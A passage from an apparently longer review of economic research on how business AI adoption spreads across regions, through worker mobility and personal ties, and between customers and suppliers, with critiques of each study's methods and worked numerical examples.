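Part of the gap in AI use between states comes from their different mixes of industries. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that nearly 40% of US businesses in information and professional services use AI, compared with less than 10% in agriculture, transport, construction, and accommodation and food services.

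A rough calculation suggests that differences in broad sectors can't explain the whole 10.9-point gap in AI use between Arizona and West Virginia. Suppose 40% of businesses in one group of sectors use AI, and 10% of all other businesses do. If the first group makes up 30% of businesses in one state and 15% in another, the states' adoption rates are 19% and 14.5%. A 10.9-point gap would require the first group's share to differ by 36 percentage points, which is probably more than it does. But broad sectors combine very different businesses, such as data consultants and small-town surveyors in professional services, so comparing narrower industries might explain more of the gap.

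Usage data for one AI product suggest that the type of work people do matters even more. Anthropic (2026) compared use of its Claude models per working-age person across US states in November 2025. States with a 1% larger share of workers in computing and mathematical occupations had 0.36% more use per person. Differences in this share accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation in use between states.

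The remaining third or so could reflect influence between users, but also other occupations, income or chance. Influence may also explain part of the two thirds, since people in computing jobs may introduce AI to colleagues and neighbours who would not otherwise have tried it. The data also describe people more than firms, because they cover conversations in Claude's consumer product, only 46% of which were for work.

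### Are the gaps narrowing?

The same places have led for some time. Fortune (2024) reported that Colorado and Washington, D.C., were already ahead in early 2024, when only 5.4% of US businesses used AI to produce goods or services. Wink finds that use has since grown in 22 of 24 large metropolitan areas, and the University of South Florida describes emerging areas as catching up.

Whether the gaps are narrowing depends partly on how they are measured. Suppose that two cities follow the S-curve from the epidemic model, with one a year behind the other:

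| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading city | 17% | 60% | 99% |
| City one year behind | 7% | 36% | 97% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 24 | 2 |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The ratio falls throughout, while the gap in percentage points first widens and then almost disappears, even though the second city is always exactly one year behind. While most US businesses have yet to adopt AI, a widening gap in points would not show that lagging places will stay behind permanently, and a falling ratio would not show that they are speeding up.

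Anthropic's data allow a more formal estimate for Claude. The company calculates an index for each state, which is 1 if the state's share of use equals its share of the working-age population. It then assumes that states move towards 1 at a steady rate:

ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months ago)

If β is 1, the gaps between states stay the same, and the smaller β is, the faster they close. Anthropic estimated a β of 0.77 by comparing August with November 2025. At that rate, a state with twice the average use would have 1.28 times the average after a year, and the gaps would shrink by 90% in a little over two years.

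This probably overstates the speed of convergence. A state that by chance has unusually many conversations in the August sample will tend to have fewer in November, which looks like convergence even if underlying use hasn't changed. To reduce this problem, Anthropic replaced each state's measured August use with a prediction based on its workforce's occupations. This raised the estimate of β to 0.89 and the time needed to close 90% of the gap to about five years. But if states with many programmers gained users faster for other reasons, such as improvements in Claude's coding, this method would understate how quickly states were otherwise converging.

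Anthropic described convergence in two to five years as about ten times faster than the spread of important technologies in the 20th century. It based the comparison on Kalyani and colleagues' study, which it cited as showing that jobs involving a new technology take around 50 years to disperse fully. But the two speeds are hard to compare, because people can start using a chatbot in minutes, while employers need much longer to create and fill jobs.

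Convergence among states has also slowed. With data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised its estimate of the time to convergence to between five and nine years. When per-person use is summed across all states, the share from the top five still fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24%. Across countries, by contrast, use became slightly more concentrated.

None of these estimates is based on tracking similar firms in different places over time, so they can't establish whether gaps are narrowing after adjusting for industry mix. Lagging states might be catching up because their firms are learning about AI, or because AI has become useful in the industries they already had. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing, say, accountancy firms of the same size in Arizona and West Virginia every few months.

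Gaps may also narrow for simple uses but stay wide for complex ones, as Forman and colleagues found for the early internet. Recent British surveys hint at this. Even in Yorkshire, which has the lowest adoption rate of any UK region, 64% of small and medium-sized firms have adopted AI, according to *Yorkshire has UK's lowest AI adoption rate among SMEs, research finds* (Ingham, 2026). *London races ahead of the rest of the UK* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a different survey, in which only a quarter of firms outside London had made AI part of their core processes and decision-making, and London was well ahead. Some of London's lead may reflect its many banks and consultancies, which have more work that AI can do.

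## Do job changes and personal ties carry AI from firm to firm?

AI tools are now available almost everywhere, but fewer places have people who know how to fit them into a business. Firms can benefit from each other's AI workers in two ways. Suppose an insurer in Boston builds an AI claims system, and one of its engineers then moves to a bank in Denver. The engineer brings know-how, including which approaches the insurer tried and dropped, so the bank learns from the insurer despite the distance. Other Boston firms can benefit even without hiring anyone from the insurer, if its project draws more engineers into the shared local labour market that Marshall described.

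A job move doesn't always create a knowledge spillover. If the engineer's experience is worth €50,000 a year to the bank and the bank pays an extra €30,000 for it, the bank gets €20,000 worth of know-how for free. If rival offers push the extra pay up to €50,000, the know-how still reaches Denver, but the bank pays full value for it. And if nobody still at the insurer understands the claims system, the know-how has moved from one firm to the other without spreading.

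Most studies of these links measure firms' productivity rather than their adoption, and the earliest ones are about information technology (IT) in general.

### What IT workers brought with them

In *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments*, Tambe and Hitt (2010) followed IT workers between listed US companies, using career histories that people had posted on a jobs website. According to the Brookings Institution, the records covered up to a sixth of the country's IT workforce over 20 years.

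Tambe and Hitt measured a company's IT intensity as the share of its staff who worked in IT. They added up the IT intensity of every firm that had supplied at least 5% of the company's new IT workers, and called the total its spillover pool. They then estimated whether companies with larger pools produced more value added (output minus materials) from the same amounts of their own capital, labour and IT.

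When Tambe and Hitt compared different companies, a pool twice as large was associated with 1.7% more value added, but the figure fell to 0.35% when they compared each company with itself over time. Lasting differences between companies therefore seem to explain most of the first figure, perhaps because well-run companies attract staff from IT-intensive ones. The smaller estimate is still about a fifth of the corresponding estimate for a company's own IT. The published version, *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (Tambe and Hitt, 2014), concludes that these spillovers contributed 20% to 30% as much to productivity growth as companies' own IT investments.

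They also split the other firms by location, counting firms as near if their headquarters were in the same county. This table shows the change in a company's value added when the IT intensity of each group doubles, based on comparing companies with themselves over time:

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that supplied many of its IT workers | 0.5% higher | 0.3% higher |
| Other firms | No detectable change | No detectable change |

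Companies thus gained no measurable benefit from being near IT-intensive firms unless they also hired from those firms. The location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to where its IT staff work, but Tambe and Hitt found a similar pattern in 2006 data on the cities where companies had offices and plants.

Tambe and Hitt ran several tests of whether good firms simply attract good workers. If so, hiring salespeople or managers from IT-intensive firms should also predict higher productivity, but it didn't. The productivity of the previous employers didn't matter either, once they adjusted for those employers' IT intensity. Adjusting for the education and experience of the new IT workers barely changed the estimate.

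These tests make the simplest version of the objection unlikely, but they don't rule out that firms hire from IT-intensive companies at the same time as they make other changes that raise productivity. A retailer overhauling its business may recruit from such companies and replace its management in the same year, and its productivity could then rise because of the new managers. Tambe and Hitt tried a statistical method meant to allow for such problems and described its results as very similar, but its estimate of the spillover was less than a third of the one from comparing companies with themselves.

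The mix of workers' previous employers may matter too. *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* (Wu, Jin and Hitt, 2018) found that companies were more productive if they hired IT workers from a more diverse network of firms, but hiring other staff from a more diverse network brought little benefit.

### Hadoop and the local supply of skills

*Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (Tambe, 2016) summarises research on the local supply of specialists in Hadoop, software for processing very large amounts of data on clusters of ordinary computers. Because the software was free and the hardware was cheap, hiring people who could run it was one of the main expenses. The retailer Sears used Hadoop to cut a marketing analysis from six weeks to one, but it and other early adopters struggled to find skilled staff.

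Tambe measured a firm's investment in Hadoop by how many of its workers listed the skill on LinkedIn. More than 30% of people with Hadoop skills worked in Silicon Valley, compared with 4% of all US IT workers. Between 2006 and 2011, investment in Hadoop was associated with 3% faster productivity growth for firms that had a lot of data and were in labour markets where other firms had also invested. Tambe found no measurable return for firms that didn't meet both conditions.

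A general boom in Silicon Valley is an unlikely explanation, because firms that had not invested in Hadoop did no better in places where it was common than elsewhere. But the firms that invested in those places may have been the ones with the best uses for Hadoop.

Location made no difference to the returns on SQL databases, an older technology whose skills were widely available. If Tambe's estimates are causal, the value of having other adopters nearby (β in the threshold model) was positive for Hadoop while Hadoop skills were scarce, and should have shrunk as universities began to teach them. This would be a temporary form of strategic complementarity. The benefit could have arisen because specialists were easier to hire or because they brought experience from other adopters. Tambe's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

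### AI workers and productivity

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used Tambe and Hitt's approach to study AI. They searched 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 for terms such as "machine learning" and identified about 1.2 million AI workers. They then mapped these workers' moves among more than 16,000 organisations and estimated the effect on 3,502 listed companies, 2,189 of which had hired AI workers from elsewhere.

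The main measure, the AI pool, is the average share of AI workers at the firms a company recruited from. If a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 10% of staff work on AI and one from a firm where 2% do, its AI pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%.

Wang and colleagues estimated that a 1% larger pool of AI workers went with 0.005% higher sales from the same inputs, so doubling the pool would add about 0.35%. Earlier studies had found larger effects for IT, of 0.02% to 0.03%, but IT workers made up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only about 0.2%. Wang and colleagues therefore consider AI spillovers two to three times as large relative to the number of workers involved. When they adjusted for companies' hiring of other IT workers, however, the AI estimate fell from 0.005% to 0.002%, so more than half of the apparent effect may have come from IT hiring in general.

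The pool was also zero in 86% of the yearly observations, so the estimate depends heavily on comparing companies that recruited experienced AI workers with companies that didn't. The two groups probably differ in many other ways.

This makes it important to know whether good firms simply attract good workers, and the AI evidence on this is weaker than the older evidence on IT. Wang and colleagues compared companies within broad industries but not each company with itself over time, because companies' sources of recruits changed little. In Tambe and Hitt's data, comparing each company with itself reduced the estimate by 80%.

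Wang and colleagues instead used an instrument based on how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a rival. Enforcement affects how easily workers can move. But the researchers averaged its strictness over the states from which each company had recruited, so the instrument depends partly on the company's choices. An ambitious company that chose to recruit in California, where such agreements are banned, would have a different value of the instrument even if its recruits contributed nothing. Their second instrument, the average AI pool of the firms that supplied the recruits, also depends on whom the company chose to recruit.

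Even if the estimates are causal, they do not show that hiring led to adoption, because a company may have used AI for years before recruiting its first specialist from another firm. Some of the increase in sales may also go to the recruits as wages, so the increase overstates what the company gets for free.

### Does it matter where the workers come from?

Wang and colleagues report that companies gain mainly by hiring AI workers from "flat and lean" firms. A flat firm has few layers of management, and a lean one develops products through quick prototypes and experiments. They argue that AI workers at such firms do a wider range of tasks and see how customers respond, which teaches them how to fit AI into a business. An engineer who has only tuned models in a separate department may find it harder to apply that experience elsewhere. Consistent with this argument, recruits from flat and lean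 firms had more roles in their job titles and received larger pay rises when they moved.

But the measure of flatness may mostly reflect firm size. Wang and colleagues divided a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, of which they distinguished up to 12. A corporation with 12,000 employees and 12 levels scores 1,000, while a start-up with 30 employees and three levels scores 10, so the corporation counts as 100 times as flat.

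The published statistics don't seem to fit this definition either. The highest reported value of the flatness measure is 12, which is the largest possible number of levels but far too low for the number of employees per level at a large firm. If the researchers used the number of levels instead, a higher value would mean more hierarchy, and the finding would be the opposite of the one they report.

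The evidence on lean firms is also fragile. Wang and colleagues identified these firms by words in job descriptions such as "experimentation", but some of the words, such as "validation" and "verification", are also common in ordinary quality control. Lean methods no longer predicted productivity once they included flatness in the same regression.

### Are AI workers spreading out?

Job moves can spread AI widely only if AI workers move to many different firms. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, mapped moves by people leaving AI jobs at listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of recipient companies took 56% of these workers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But in an average year, 27% of the most central American companies in the AI network lost that status, compared with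 under 10% in the network for other workers. The data leave out moves to start-ups and other unlisted firms, where know-how might spread further.

Li and colleagues considered a company central if it hired from companies that were themselves central. A typical increase in centrality (one standard deviation) went with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year, even after they adjusted for the number of AI workers and permanent differences between companies. Enterprise value is roughly the cost of buying the whole company and paying off its debts. The link with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance.

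Investors may value the know-how that recruits bring. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that improving prospects may attract both investors and AI workers to a company, in which case hiring would be a sign of the company's success rather than the cause of it.

### Do new adopters hire from earlier ones?

Hobler (2025), in *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, studies adoption itself. Using LinkedIn profiles from digitally intensive industries in US cities, Hobler counted a firm as an adopter from the first year it employed someone whose job title or description mentioned AI. The study covers predictive AI, the main kind that firms adopted in the 2010s.

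Hobler calculated how much more likely a firm was to hire a worker from an earlier adopter than from a non-adopter. This excess probability rose by 15% when the firm adopted AI. At first, the extra hires were mostly experienced workers, which suggests that firms wanted practical knowledge as well as technical skills.

Part of such a jump could be automatic. If a firm hires its first AI engineer from an adopter, that hire both makes the firm an adopter and counts as a move from an adopter. In some calculations, Hobler therefore leaves out the workers used to identify adopters.

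The order of events is harder to establish, since a hospital may hire people with AI experience because it has already decided to use AI. Even then, the supply of experienced people could determine how soon the hospital can carry out its plan. This would fit the finding that AI jobs grew more slowly where a state border lay between an area and its nearest AI hotspot. A better test would be to follow workers who lost their jobs when a firm that used AI closed, and check whether the firms that hired them adopted AI sooner than similar firms.

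Hobler also built a model in which workers and employers learn from each other, and matched it to the American data. In the model, AI takes about 12 years to reach half of its potential users. If workers change jobs less often, as in many European countries, it takes about 20 years. This delay follows partly from the assumption that workers carry know-how between firms, so it only shows how much mobility would matter if they do. The estimate may not apply to chatbots, which need less specialised knowledge.

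The model also provides a reason to subsidise early adopters. They train workers whom other firms later hire, but have little incentive to consider that benefit. Hobler finds that a temporary subsidy increases welfare, while a persistent one can reduce it because firms eventually compete too hard for the same workers.

### University ties between company chairs

Know-how could also spread between executives who stay in their jobs but know each other. *Alumni Networks, Board Characteristics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026), by a researcher at Peking University, covers 579 Chinese listed companies in 2018. Of their chairs, 431 had attended the same university as at least one other. A company tended to adopt more AI if the companies led by its chair's fellow alumni did too, even after adjusting for industry, province and company size.

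The main measure of AI adoption, however, was the value of machinery and equipment per employee, which could rank a steelworks with old furnaces far above a software company that rents its computers. The researcher acknowledges this problem and found similar results with estimates of robot use and with AI terms in annual reports. But the robot estimates start from industry totals, and companies can write about AI without using it.

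The measure of personal ties is also weak. The researcher gave chairs from the same university slightly different code numbers and assumed that those with closer numbers had stronger ties. These numbers do not show how well two chairs know each other, or whether they have met.

The researcher concludes that alumni influence crosses industries and regions, because the link lost statistical significance each time the analysis was restricted to ties between companies in the same industry, the same province or neighbouring places. But these restrictions also remove most of the data. If a chair has ten fellow alumni in the sample and only one works in the same industry, the restricted analysis uses a tenth of the ties and could easily miss a real effect. To show that influence crosses industries, the researcher would have to estimate it from ties between companies in different industries.

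Sorting could also explain the main result. A university known for metallurgy may produce many chairs of companies with expensive machinery, and broad industry categories won't capture all the similarities between these companies. The data also cover only one year, so researchers can't tell whether a company bought its equipment before or after its chair took over. They could learn more by following companies that replace their chairs, since a new chair brings different university ties to a company whose factories and products are still the same.

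## Does AI adoption spread between customers and suppliers?

A firm's main customer may know its work better than its neighbours do. Customers inspect suppliers' factories, send them forecasts and complain when deliveries are late, and firms could learn about AI through any of these contacts. If a supermarket chain begins to forecast its sales with AI, the bakery that supplies it may see how accurate the forecasts are and buy similar software. The bakery could also adopt AI first, and its staff could show the supermarket what it can do. Economists call the bakery upstream and the supermarket downstream, because bread flows from the bakery to the supermarket.

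Other events can look like influence in the data. The supermarket might drop the bakery for one that already uses AI. Or the supermarket's orders might become more predictable, so the bakery wastes less bread without using AI itself.

### From customers to suppliers

Cen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Along the Supply Chain*, tracked US listed companies' hiring of people with AI skills from 2009 to 2019. According to CUHK Business School's summary of the study, *Beyond cargo, supply chain also transfers AI*, increases at a main customer tended to come a year before increases at its suppliers. The pattern held within individual customer-supplier pairs, and market-wide and industry trends did not explain it.

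The researchers also replaced each customer's suppliers with companies that had never dealt with it, and the pattern disappeared. This is a check on existing data, although CUHK Business School calls it a controlled experiment. If makers of car parts tended to hire AI staff a year after carmakers did, whoever their customers were, a carmaker's hiring would also predict hiring at parts makers it had never bought from. The check is informative only if the replacements resemble the real suppliers, since a hotel chain would be a poor substitute for a parts maker. It also can't rule out events that affect only a customer and its own suppliers, such as a joint project to build an electric car.

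A supplier may adopt AI because it learns from its customer, or mainly to keep the customer's business, which Cen and colleagues call catering. They conclude that learning matters more. Suppliers' AI adoption was notably higher when they hired managers who had worked for their main customers. Suppliers also responded more strongly to nearby customers, and the response weakened when a customer moved farther away.

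The evidence from company relocations is useful because it compares the same two companies at different distances. But a customer that moves away may start to buy from suppliers near its new site. Its old suppliers would then have less reason to please it and fewer chances to learn from it, so the test doesn't clearly separate learning from catering to the customer. As with other job moves, a supplier may recruit such managers because it has already decided to use AI.

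How many AI staff a firm has is also an imperfect measure of how much it uses AI. CUHK Business School gives the example of Foxconn, which supplies Apple and now builds servers for Nvidia's AI chips. A manufacturer can build such servers without using much AI in its own factories. If it hires AI specialists to design products for a customer, its AI workforce grows because the customer is selling more AI equipment, even if the manufacturer hasn't learned to use AI itself.

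### Does publishing research help suppliers to adopt?

Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Publishing to Coordinate*, propose that suppliers follow customers that publish AI research in adopting AI. Suppose a supplier could buy an AI inspection system tailored to one customer for €150,000. The system is worth €300,000 if the customer sticks to its AI plans and €50,000 if it abandons them. If the supplier puts the chance that the customer will stick to its plans at 30%, the system's expected value is only €125,000, so the supplier doesn't buy it. If published research raises that chance to 60%, the expected value is €200,000 and the supplier buys. Each supplier also knows that the others can see the publications, which matters if a supplier's system works better when the other suppliers have one too.

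Jiao and colleagues tested whether AI adoption spreads from companies to their suppliers, using data on US listed companies from 2014 to 2019. They counted each company's AI publications, meaning those with at least one author from the company, and measured adoption by the average number of AI-skilled employees at its suppliers. A one-standard-deviation increase in publications went with 7.1% more AI staff at suppliers the next year, or about one extra person per supplier. But a standard deviation is hard to interpret because companies published AI research in only 2% of the yearly observations. A simpler version of the regression implies that suppliers had about 31% more AI staff after years in which a company published any AI research.

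A company's publications did not predict AI employment at its competitors, customers or business partners. The result for competitors makes an industry-wide AI boom an unlikely explanation. The estimate for partners was half as large as the one for suppliers, but it was too imprecise to show that partners respond less.

The comparison with patents is similarly uncertain. Jiao and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only for publications, and they argue that patents discourage suppliers by restricting the use of an invention. But the estimate for patents was more than half as large and just missed significance at the looser 10% level, so the difference may be due to chance. They also found stronger effects in industries with shorter relationships, more suppliers, longer supply chains and suppliers from more industries, consistent with their theory, but none of these four differences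 is significant at the conventional 5% level.

In Jiao and colleagues' study, a company's AI workforce did not clearly predict its suppliers' AI workforce. This seems to contradict Cen and colleagues, but the findings may be compatible, because Cen and colleagues looked at suppliers' main customers, while Jiao and colleagues averaged over all of a company's recorded suppliers. A factory that sells 40% of its output to one carmaker has more reason to follow that carmaker in adopting AI than a factory that sells it 1%.

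### From suppliers to customers

The strongest evidence that suppliers influence customers concerns robots. In *Technology spillovers, diffusion and rivalry in firm networks*, Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano (2026) used records of sales between firms to compare an adopter's customers with firms that had no connection to it. After a firm adopted advanced technology, its customers became more productive and more likely to adopt such technology themselves, relative to the unconnected firms. According to an earlier abstract of the study, in the American Economic Association conference programme *Technology Diffusion and Firm Networks* (2026), the firms were Turkish and the technology was robots. The sales data came from value-added tax records, which the researchers matched with customs and employment data.

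Bilgin and colleagues used staggered event studies and adjusted for each firm's expected exposure to adopters. They also followed relationships that already existed, so a customer could not enter the comparison by switching to a supplier with robots.

These methods can't rule out a shock that affects both firms. If exports of Turkish cars boom, a maker of car seats and the carmaker that buys them may both install robots. But the seat maker would probably buy other equipment too, and its customers should then seem to gain from that equipment as well. Customers showed no similar gains when suppliers invested in other kinds of capital, so a general boom is a less likely explanation.

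Bilgin and colleagues found, surprisingly, that customers' gains did not increase systematically with how much they bought from the adopter. If cheaper parts were the main benefit, customers that bought more should gain more. For example, if robots cut the price of a supplier's parts by 5%, a customer that spends a fifth of its budget on those parts saves 1% of its costs, while one that spends a fiftieth saves 0.1%. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that customers instead gain knowledge that leads them to reorganise their work. A production manager can learn a lot from one visit to a supplier's factory, even if the company buys little there.

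Better parts could still matter, because a faulty valve can stop an expensive machine. More reliable valves might therefore help a small buyer as much as a large one. In the earlier abstract, the researchers attributed the gains to better inputs. They also found that customers gained more when the supplier's robots were of higher quality, judged by import price and country of origin.

Koymen Ozer, Lo Turco and Maggioni (2025), in *Automation Imports and Upgrading in Firm Production Networks*, used data on Turkish manufacturers from 2009 to 2020. Firms that imported automation equipment improved the quality of their products and lowered their prices relative to that quality. Firms that bought from them also benefited, but there was no significant effect on firms that supplied them. This is further evidence that automation gives customers better inputs, but it doesn't show that the customers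 adopted automation themselves.

Customs data may miss many robot users. If most Turkish adopters buy from integrators, as Hungarian ones do, studies based on import data will count some adopters as non-adopters. Some importers may also be integrators. Their customers would then become more productive by buying robots rather than by learning from a supplier that used them.

### When competitors adopt

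Bilgin and colleagues found that competitors' adoption had negative short-run effects. In their earlier abstract, they reported these effects among connected firms that sold to the same customers. For example, if two seat makers supply one carmaker and only one installs robots, the other may lose orders.

But ESCoE's *Technology spillovers, diffusion, and rivalry in firm networks* (2025), a summary of a talk on the project, reports that a firm also became more likely to adopt robots when its competitors did, and attributes this to "arms races". Competitors can therefore harm a firm and encourage it to adopt at the same time, as in the first example of the two parcel carriers. The same rivalry would appear as a negative spillover in a study of profits alone and as a positive peer effect in a study of adoption alone.

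ESCoE also reports that firms became more likely to adopt robots when their customers did. Robot adoption may therefore spread in both directions along the supply chain, even though Koymen Ozer and colleagues found that the product improvements reached only customers.

It is less clear whether these results apply to AI. A robot can change the product a customer receives, as can an AI system that checks parts for defects. But a supplier that uses a chatbot to write emails probably gives its customers little to notice or copy.

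Paulo Bastos, Katherine Stapleton and colleagues studied a wider range of technologies in the same American Economic Association programme, using online job adverts from 17 countries between 2014 and 2022. Firms that had bought from establishments in the places where a technology originated, or had worked with them on innovation, later had faster growth in jobs involving that technology. About a third of adverts for such jobs came from Fortune 500 companies and their affiliates, buyers, suppliers or innovation partners. These connections mattered in addition to geographical distance.

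However, the buyers may already have differed from other firms. A bank that bought software from a company in San Jose in 2012 was probably more interested in technology than the average bank, and might have hired AI engineers early even without that purchase.

### Partners of partners

Influence might also pass through a supplier to firms that never deal with each other directly. Carvalho and Voigtländer (2014) studied the related question of how producers find new inputs. In *Input Diffusion and the Evolution of Production Networks*, they argue that a producer looks first at what its suppliers use.

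They measured the distance between US manufacturing industries in 1967 by counting the links that separated them. For instance, makers of X-ray equipment did not buy batteries, but they bought from an industry that did, so the distance was two. By 1977 they were buying batteries directly. Cigarette makers were four links from batteries and never bought any in the period studied. Across all industries, the share of pairs that began to trade directly by 2002 fell steeply with distance:

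| Distance in 1967 | Share that later traded directly |
|---|---|
| Two links | 22% |
| Three links | 9% |
| Five links | Less than 5% |

Many of these purchases happened only once. If an input counts as adopted only when purchases reached at least $1 million over at least 15 years, the share for industries two links apart falls from 22% to 4.9%. The share still declines as the number of links between industries grows.

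Similar industries tend to be close together in such a network, so X-ray makers might have begun to buy batteries even if they had learned nothing from their suppliers. Carvalho and Voigtländer tested this by measuring closeness through customers instead of suppliers. If similarity explained the pattern, this measure should also have predicted which inputs an industry adopts, but it didn't. They found a similar pattern among listed companies, and adjusting for the physical distance between companies did not change it. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether firms learn about inputs through their suppliers or find it easier to use inputs that are technologically close to what they already make.

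The study concerns what firms buy, so it is more relevant to AI products that firms buy than to AI they build themselves. For example, a hospital might hear of an AI scheduling tool from a laundry company that uses it, then buy the tool from the same developer.

Bilgin and colleagues also report in their earlier abstract that the productivity gains from suppliers' robots extended beyond direct trading links. But influence on adoption should weaken with each link in the supply chain. If a rise of ten percentage points in adoption among a firm's suppliers makes it three points more likely to adopt, the same rise among its suppliers' suppliers would add only 0.9 points through its direct suppliers. The combined effect could still be large, because a firm with 20 suppliers that each have 20 suppliers can have up to 400 indirect partners.

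### Do firms follow customers and suppliers alike?

Studies of digital technology in general have found that both customers and suppliers influence a firm's adoption. *Digital strategy ripples* (2025) analysed the text of quarterly conference calls, in which executives report to investors and answer analysts' questions. Firms followed both their customers and their suppliers in adopting digital strategies. Long-term partners and firms at the centre of the supply network had more influence.

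Executives can talk about digital strategy without changing how their company works. They may also talk about it because analysts ask. Firms aligned more closely with their partners when they faced more scrutiny from analysts enthusiastic about digital technology. If such an analyst asks a carmaker about AI in March and one of its suppliers in June, the supplier will seem to have followed the carmaker.

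Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Peer Effects in Corporate Digital Transformation within Supply Chain Networks*, counted words related to AI, big data, cloud computing, blockchain and other digital technology in the annual reports of Chinese listed companies from 2011 to 2020. They found that companies used more of these words if their customers and suppliers did. The link was stronger between companies in different regions and industries, so shared local or industry conditions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

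The study can't show who influenced whom, because it compares a company's words with its partners' words in the same year. It adjusts for industry, year and traits such as company size and research spending, but not for all permanent differences between companies, so the tendency of similar companies to trade with each other could explain part of the link. The sample is also small, with 2,923 observations, because Hu and colleagues could include only relationships in which both companies were listed.

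Business partners may also adopt AI at similar rates because they share technology vendors. Flavio Calvino and colleagues studied multinationals in 30 countries from 2019 to 2022, according to the American Economic Association's programme. Subsidiaries were more likely to adopt AI after their headquarters had, and sharing a cloud-computing vendor mattered more than being close to headquarters, perhaps because shared systems make AI easier to transfer. But a carmaker and its supplier that use the same cloud vendor could also adopt AI in the same year because the vendor offered it to both.

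The studies disagree about whether longer relationships strengthen the effect. *Digital strategy ripples* found more influence from long-term partners, and Hu and colleagues found stronger effects in more stable supply chains. Both findings fit the idea that companies learn from each other through repeated contact. Jiao and colleagues, however, found stronger effects in industries with short relationships. They argue that companies have a greater need for a public sign of commitment when they hardly know their partners. Another possible explanation is that companies in those industries change suppliers more often.

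### Influencing suppliers or replacing them

Suppose a carmaker adopts AI and has ten suppliers, three of which already use it. Over the next year, two more of its suppliers might adopt AI. Alternatively, the carmaker might replace two suppliers that don't use AI with two that do. The number of AI users among its current suppliers would be the same in both cases:

| | Before | Two suppliers adopt AI | Carmaker replaces two suppliers |
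|---|---|---|---|
| Current suppliers that use AI | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Original ten suppliers that use AI | 30% | 50% | 30% |

Jiao and colleagues' outcome is an average over a company's suppliers. Unless they hold the group of suppliers fixed, this average can rise without any supplier hiring an AI specialist, because the company may replace one supplier with another that already employs more of them. They adjust for the number of suppliers, but that doesn't account for replacements. Only data on the original suppliers can show whether suppliers adopted AI or the company switched suppliers.

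Supplier replacement would also produce other patterns that Jiao and colleagues attribute to coordination. A company chooses its suppliers but not its competitors, so replacement would create a link with suppliers' AI staff but not with competitors'. The link would be stronger in industries with short supplier relationships, because companies there replace suppliers more often.

Another problem is that companies with no recorded suppliers are given a supplier average of zero, and they account for at least three quarters of the yearly observations. A company's average could therefore jump simply because the database recorded its first supplier. Jiao and colleagues could address both problems by following the suppliers that each company had in 2014.

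Companies seem to choose suppliers partly for their AI capability. *Does Supply Chain Digitalization Policy Reshape Supplier Selection?* (2026) studied a pilot programme, begun in 2018, in which the Chinese government told 266 firms to make their supply chains more digital. Using data on 2,843 listed companies from 2014 to 2023, the researchers compared pilot firms with others before and after the pilot firms joined. They rated suppliers' AI capability from AI-related patents and the text of company reports. The programme raised the share of new suppliers with above-median AI capability by about 3.2 percentage points. The effect grew over time, and there was no sign of it before firms joined.

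An effect of this size would change a supply chain only slowly. A firm that has 100 suppliers and replaces 20 of them each year would gain 0.64 extra AI-capable suppliers a year (3.2% of 20). But the 3.2% figure measures only the change due to the programme. The effect was weaker among firms that had been more focused on AI beforehand, which the researchers attribute to those firms already considering AI when they chose suppliers. If so, replacing suppliers with AI-capable ones may be most common among the AI adopters that other studies treat as a source of influence.

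Choosing AI-capable suppliers and influencing suppliers to adopt AI can overlap. A supplier that hears of the programme might adopt AI to win a pilot firm's business. It would count as a newly chosen AI-capable supplier, even though the prospect of the contract had led it to adopt.

Adoption can also change which suppliers a firm uses, for reasons unrelated to the suppliers' own technology. Cilekoglu, Moreno and Ramos (2021), in *The Impact of Robot Adoption on Global Sourcing*, found that firms that adopted robots concentrated their purchases less on particular suppliers. If these firms added suppliers that are large exporters, the new suppliers may use more robots than the existing ones, even if the firms never asked about robots.

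Cen and colleagues followed the same pairs of firms, which prevents newly chosen suppliers from creating a false effect. But a bias can remain if researchers stop following suppliers when the customer drops them. In the example, seven of the ten suppliers don't use AI. Suppose two of the seven will adopt it next year whatever the carmaker does, and the carmaker drops three of the other five. Two of the remaining four then adopt, a rate of 50%, compared with 29% among all seven. Researchers can avoid this bias by following every supplier that a customer had before adopting AI, including those it later drops.

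### Gains without adoption

UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI* describes a study by Shucheng Miao, Christopher Tang and colleagues of 239 US manufacturers and 796 of their suppliers. Suppliers became more efficient when their customers committed to AI, even if the suppliers did not deploy AI themselves. The researchers measured the manufacturers' commitment to AI by their job adverts, and the suppliers' efficiency by inventory turnover, which is how often a firm sells and replaces its stock. The efficiency gains were larger after two years and in more complex supply chains.

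The likely reason is that AI helps manufacturers forecast demand and plan production, so their orders to suppliers become steadier. Suppose a manufacturer orders 100 parts a week on average, but sometimes as many as 140. Its supplier needs 40 extra parts in stock to meet every order. If better forecasts keep orders below 110, 10 extra parts are enough.

Studies that measure only suppliers' productivity, costs or stock therefore can't show that AI adoption has spread. Researchers have to measure suppliers' adoption directly, as Cen and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues tried to do by measuring AI staff. Bilgin and colleagues measured both performance and adoption, and their earlier abstract reports that firms linked to robot adopters gained even if they did not adopt robots. Comparing partners that adopt with partners that don't could show how much of the gain depends on adoption, although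 the two groups may differ in other ways.

A customer's AI could make a supplier less likely to adopt its own. If a supermarket shares accurate forecasts with its bakery, the bakery has less to gain from forecasting software. In the threshold model, β would then be negative for forecasting tools, even if it were positive for a system that automatically exchanges orders with the supermarket.

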